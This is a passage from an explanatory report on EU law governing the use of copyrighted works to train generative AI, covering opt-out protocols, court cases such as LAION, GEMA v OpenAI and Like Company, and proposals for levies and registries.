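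The Code of Practice of 2025 has a similar aim. Under Measure 1.3, signatories promise to follow robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main developer of internet standards, shows to be workable. They also promise to respect other protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically sound, widely used by rightholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level talks. A rightholder may still opt out in any other appropriate way. A developer could therefore keep every promise in the Code and still infringe copyright by missing a valid opt-out that the Code does not cover.

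The Commission opened a consultation on 1 December 2025 to find agreed protocols. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to hold two workshops and then publish a list, which it would review at least every two years. The consultation started from a May 2025 EUIPO study, which identified seven methods besides robots.txt, including TDMRep, C2PA, a file called ai.txt and a "do not train" registry.

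Open Future's *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), its reply to the Commission's survey, shows how quickly opt-out methods can disappear. In 2023 Keller and Warso thought Spawning, the company behind ai.txt and the registry, had the most support, with more than 1.4 billion claimed opt-outs. By January 2026 neither ai.txt nor the registry seemed to have an active maintainer, and Spawning's tools for them were no longer available. Open Future had seen only limited use of TDMRep, mostly by news publishers close to its development. TDMRep's developers claim in a presentation on the site of the web standards body W3C (2025) that its users include major book and academic publishers and newspapers.

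The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. Picture agencies, represented by CEPIC, wanted the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata because photographers and news organisations have used it for over twenty years. In *Copyright & AI*, published by the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project, de Champris (2026) rejected all seven methods under discussion and complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. He argued that mandatory protocols not backed by a standards body would raise costs and fragment the web, and that embedded metadata cannot reliably show who owns a work. He wanted the Commission to leave the matter to standards bodies such as the IETF.

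His point about metadata is sound, and Open Future also warns that files lose their C2PA information as they circulate. But it does not apply to TDMRep's website settings, which, like robots.txt, depend on control of a server. Waiting for a formal standard also hurts rightsholders more than developers, because under Article 4 developers may keep mining works whose owners have found no valid way to opt out. The Code gives developers little reason to hurry, because a protocol without a standards body's backing needs general agreement, including theirs.

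Rightholders had complained about this for years. The head of a European composers' alliance told Desmarais, in *EU's AI Act doesn't do enough to protect artists' copyright*, that artists did not know how to opt out while companies were already using their work. Some authors' societies had written to AI companies asking for licences and received no answer. According to Senftleben, a society can declare an opt-out for all its members on its own website, but the works are elsewhere, so it must also tell developers which works it means and where to find them. The Parliament's resolution calls existing systems "often impractical".

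### A registry and a new signal

In the summer of 2026 the Commission published a feasibility study on an EU registry of opt-outs, which COMMUNIA had requested two years earlier. The study found existing methods fragmented and often ineffective, and suggested that a registry based on fingerprints could help, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* explains that a rightholder's software computes a fingerprint and records it with the opt-out. A developer then computes the fingerprint of a file it has obtained and checks for a match, so one entry can cover copies on any number of websites.

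The proposed EU registry would suit the photographer better than robots.txt, but she would still have to register her pictures. In Britain, creators objected to a planned opt-out because individuals and small businesses could not manage it across many platforms and copies. The EU registry would not decide who owns a work. Registration would be only one way of opting out, so a developer could not treat a picture's absence from the registry as permission. The Commission has yet to decide whether to build it. On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) reported that there was still no agreed standard and that robots.txt was not respected. It proposed both a standard and an EU registry.

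Less than two weeks later, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that by 2027 they would support a new instruction in robots.txt. A few lines would tell all crawlers that a site's owner refuses AI training, without naming each crawler. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal comes from an Anthropic employee and has no official standing at the IETF, where a working group has been developing other drafts for nearly two years. So the Code does not yet oblige its signatories to follow it, although Cooper expects that support from four large companies could make it the usual method anyway. The proposal has no matching instruction for search. It is also still a signal about a website, so the photographer could refuse training on her own site, but the magazines would still decide for the copies on theirs.

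## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over whether the exceptions cover training

No one seems to have published a rebuttal of COMMUNIA's 2023 paper specifically. Many others share its central claim, that training an AI model counts as text and data mining (TDM), so opponents can attack the claim without mentioning COMMUNIA. Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, and Tim Dornis, a lawyer, reject the claim in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* but call it the prevailing view in Europe. Most scholars, judges and politicians who have addressed the question since 2023 were therefore not replying to COMMUNIA, even when they disagreed with it.

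### Expression and foresight

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the facts she reports. A researcher who counts mentions of inflation in 10,000 news articles wants facts about the articles. But a company that trains a chatbot on them wants it to write fluent prose, so the journalists' phrasing is part of what makes the articles useful. Stober and Dornis conclude that generative training "fundamentally differs" from text and data mining and that the exceptions don't cover it. In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Lucchi worries that applying the exception to such "expressive and synthetic" training could distort its purpose.

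The directive's definition of TDM does not draw this line. A program that identifies an anonymous novelist from the rhythm of her sentences also analyses expression, and few people would deny that it mines text. In *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, concluded that the exceptions cover the development of generative models. It relied on the breadth of the definition and on the AI Act's assumption that the mining rules apply.

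But the society thought developers cannot rely on the exceptions when they release a model, build it into a product or generate output. It was also unsure whether all the copying that leads up to training counts as TDM. It agreed with COMMUNIA on the main point, but did not agree that existing law "sufficiently" answers the questions about training data.

Critics also argue that legislators in 2019 did not have generative AI in mind. That matters less if they chose wording broad enough to cover later techniques. The society accepted that legislators could not have fully anticipated generative AI but still applied the exceptions to training. Lucchi instead took the point as a reason for the EU to consider requiring permission before training. He summarizes Article 4 as allowing the use of protected works unless their owners opt out, so his objection is at least partly about what the law should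 be.

### Which losses count under the three-step test?

The three-step test, which COMMUNIA's paper left out, has become the basis for one of the main objections to its reading of the exceptions. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, cites the test as a reason to doubt that the exceptions cover generative AI. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* makes a similar argument, treating AI output's ability to replace original works as relevant to the test.

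The European Copyright Society disagreed about which losses a court may consider. Suppose a novelist loses €3,000 in sales to machine-written romances and could also have earned €200 by licensing her books for training. In the society's view, the €3,000 is irrelevant under Article 4 because the loss comes from selling a finished model's output, and the exception concerns only the copying done to train the model. The €200 might count because selling training licences is a way of exploiting the work at the training stage.

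Article 4 protects her from that smaller loss only if she can opt out in a way that developers will find and obey. Otherwise she loses the licence fee as well.

The society's distinction is easier to apply than the alternative, which would require a judge to predict a model's effect on the book market before deciding whether its developer could lawfully copy a book. It also gives the novelist no copyright remedy for her larger loss unless the output copies her work. The society said it was interpreting the law, not endorsing the result, and it wanted the EU to ensure fair payment for authors and performers.

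### Hamburg: a dataset and a photographer

Courts addressed the question indirectly. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes datasets for machine learning, over one of his pictures. LAION's dataset contains the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves, but LAION had downloaded the images to check them against their descriptions. On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg District Court ruled for LAION. Quintais reports that the court accepted that LAION was a research organisation and that the German version of the Article 3 exception covered its copying, even though commercial developers also used its datasets.

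The judgment concerned making a dataset, a step before training. It also led to concern that companies might avoid opt-outs by leaving the copying to researchers. The European Copyright Society asked for clearer rules to prevent this. The risk was smaller in LAION's case because a company that wanted to train on the pictures would still have to download them itself.

The stock photo agency that displayed Kneschke's picture had barred automated programs in terms of use written in ordinary language. The district court did not have to decide whether those terms were a valid opt-out under Article 4, but suggested that they could be, since software can now interpret such language. A month later, an Amsterdam court leaned toward the opposite view. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* describes this as the difference between a declaration addressed to people and a protocol addressed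 to machines.

In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that LAION could rely on the general mining exception as well as the research one, and that the agency's opt-out, written in prose, was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The same wording might therefore bind a developer whose crawler can interpret it today. That helps creators who can rely only on a website's terms, but developers have to guess when software became able to interpret such terms.

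### Munich: lyrics inside a model

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in answer to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The judges found copies of the lyrics both in the models and in the chatbot's answers. They accepted that the mining exception can cover the copying needed to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in a model afterwards.

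The ruling contradicts COMMUNIA's assumption that models "in no way" store the works used to train them, but not its claim that training is a form of TDM. A developer could copy a million songs lawfully under Article 4 and still infringe copyright in the few that its model memorises. Stober and Dornis likewise treat memorisation as a separate problem that would exist even if the exceptions covered training. The ruling was a first-instance judgment about particular lyrics and does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

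### Luxembourg: the Advocate General's opinion

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union came from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites. It claims that Google trained the models behind the Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles. It also claims that the chatbot reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the Court's 2026 press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training involves copying, whether Article 4 permits it, and whether the chatbot's answers infringe the separate right that the CDSM Directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications.

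An Advocate General gives the Court independent advice before the judges decide. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised them not to answer the two questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He found nothing to show that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the right the publisher relied on could not apply to it.

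Szpunar nevertheless discussed training at length, to help the Court in case it disagreed with him. In his view, training involves copying, the exception generally covers those copies, and the three-step test "does not call for a different interpretation". He considered training a special case that neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudices rightholders. This strongly supports COMMUNIA's reading, and on the three-step test it fills a gap in the 2023 paper. But an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, and he warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

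Advocate General Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Quintais explains in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that a publisher could object if answers systematically keep an article's recognisable form of expression, to the point where readers no longer need the original. A chatbot may still report the facts. If Google's chatbot repeated the distinctive wording of the dolphin story to everyone who asked about it, the publisher might have a claim even though training on the story was lawful.

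Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticised the opinion's economics. He counted 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source, and objected most to the premise that publishers can bargain. COMMUNIA made a similar assumption in 2023 when it wrote that opting out gives creators a position from which to negotiate. A small publisher that depends on Google for its readers may be unable to use its right to refuse.

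The case was still before the Court when Schrepel wrote on 16 November, and the Court usually gives judgment several months after an opinion. If the judges follow Szpunar's opinion, they will say nothing binding about training. That would disappoint the European Commission, which told Parliament in 2026 that the Court would interpret Article 4 in this case. Hungarian courts have sent the Court two more cases on generative AI and copyright, so it may get another opportunity to rule on training.

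### Parliament and the Commission

The European Parliament took up the question without waiting for the Court. Axel Voss, a German member, drafted the resolution on copyright and generative AI that Parliament adopted in March 2026. In his first draft, from mid-2025, he described generative training as "currently not covered" by the TDM exceptions. He wanted a new exception or a wider Article 4 to cover it, and an immediate duty on AI providers to pay for protected content.

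In *A first look into the JURI draft report on copyright and AI*, written for COMMUNIA, Nobre and Nielbock objected more to Voss's reasoning than to his proposal to mention AI training explicitly in Article 4. They wrote that the mention might have seemed "redundant even", but Voss based it on the claim that current law did not cover training. If that were true, developers and researchers who had already relied on the exceptions would have been infringing copyright. They also could not see how the Commission could impose a temporary payment without first changing the law.

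Voss's opponents won a partial concession, and by January 2026 the draft referred only to "ambiguities" in how the exceptions apply. COMMUNIA still urged the legal affairs committee to reject it, insisting that the exceptions were "clearly applicable to AI training". It objected most strongly to a new passage asking the Commission to explore "full control" for press and news media over the use of their content by generative AI. Developers would have needed explicit consent from these media, which would in effect have removed news from the TDM exceptions and given its owners more protection than novelists or illustrators have.

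Parliament adopted the resolution anyway. It considered existing EU law insufficient and called for more voluntary licensing and fair payment. The Commission replied that it was examining the effect and relevance of the exceptions as part of a review of the CDSM Directive, and promised to explore ways to make licensing easier. It did not accept or reject Parliament's criticism of the exceptions.

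The Commission then asked for views on possible legislation. A call for evidence closed in June, and a more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November, as The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported. AI was one of the consultation's four subjects. Germany and ten other states called for new rules in November. The Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance representing more than 140,000 German creators and performers, expects the Commission to present its initiative in the first quarter of 2027.

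### COMMUNIA asks for confirmation

In 2023 COMMUNIA wrote that Articles 3 and 4 provide "a clear legal framework" for training. Its *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) reported "significant legal uncertainty" about how the exceptions apply to AI development and asked for a law that would "explicitly clarify" that training and developing AI systems are forms of TDM.

COMMUNIA still read the exceptions as covering training. It asked legislators to confirm that the exceptions "currently" protect training, so that the new law would not imply, as Voss's first draft did, that earlier training was illegal. But it had changed its view of whether other people could rely on its reading, and it now requested a clarification that its own staff had called nearly redundant in 2025.

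COMMUNIA's main evidence came from public-interest developers. Suppose a university uses public money to train a language model for scientific research and has to publish the weights under an open licence. Any company may then download the model and sell a service based on it. If that use takes the university outside Article 3, the university has to respect every valid opt-out in its training data. COMMUNIA reports that such developers feel compelled to rely on Article 4 for this reason, and that some research organisations avoid the exceptions altogether. It wants the law to state that openly publishing weights and datasets is compatible with Article 3.

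Article 3 does not let anyone publish a dataset of protected works, so allowing this would go further than confirming the existing rules. COMMUNIA found that twenty member states let researchers share protected material in some form and seven do not. For this reason, it also proposed a broad EU research exception that would cover sharing.

Other obstacles are practical. Libraries told COMMUNIA that publishers had suspended access to paid resources, or threatened to, when they suspected mining. COMMUNIA asked for a quick way to resolve such disputes, and for protection from damages when an institution reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. None of its nine recommendations concerns the opt-out, which was central to the 2023 paper.

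### Who should be paid?

The 2023 paper treated payment as something rightholders could negotiate after opting out. In 2026 COMMUNIA proposed a levy on commercial AI systems in the EU that were trained on publicly available information. The money would go to heritage institutions, scientific repositories, public-interest AI infrastructure and projects such as Wikipedia, whose servers bear a growing load from AI crawlers.

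COMMUNIA did not want the levy to compensate anyone for "individual acts of copying". This fits its view of the law, because a developer that copies lawfully under an exception owes the rightholder nothing. In October, COMMUNIA member Creative Commons also proposed a levy with "no remuneration right". Neither proposal would directly help an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator.

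On 10 November 2026, Paul Keller, COMMUNIA's president in 2023, made a different proposal in *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published by his think tank, Open Future. He argued that individual licensing mostly benefits the largest AI developers and rightholders, and cannot cover most of the content used in training. Under his proposal, companies would pay a share of their EU revenue from selling access to models into a single fund. In return, rightholders could no longer use Article 4 to opt publicly available works out of training.

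| Proposal | Training on publicly available works | Who would receive money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMMUNIA, 2023 | Allowed unless the rightholder opts out | Rightholders who negotiate a licence |
| Lucchi, 2025 | Possibly only with prior permission | Rightholders, through a statutory scheme |
| COMMUNIA, 2026 | Allowed under the existing exceptions | Public-interest institutions and projects |
| Open Future, 2026 | Allowed, with no opt-out | Mostly creators and rightholders, with a fixed share for public-interest institutions |

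Keller's proposal keeps COMMUNIA's 2023 position that developers should not need permission for every work, but drops its position that creators should be able to refuse. In 2023 he defended the opt-out as a way for creators to organise and bargain for a share of revenue. He now wants the law to guarantee that share. Authors and performers could not waive their right to it, and collecting societies would distribute the money.

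Each creator's payment would depend on figures that Keller leaves open. If a company earned €500 million from model access in the EU and paid 3% of it, the fund would receive €15 million. If a million creators and rightholders shared 70% of that equally, each would receive €10.50. The actual fund would have more companies paying in and more people with a claim than this example.

Under Keller's scheme, rightholders could keep their works out of the scheme by putting them behind a paywall. A newspaper with subscribers can do this, but an illustrator who shows her portfolio publicly to attract clients would have to hide it to keep it out of training. Article 4 lets her, at least in principle, show her work and still refuse its use for training.
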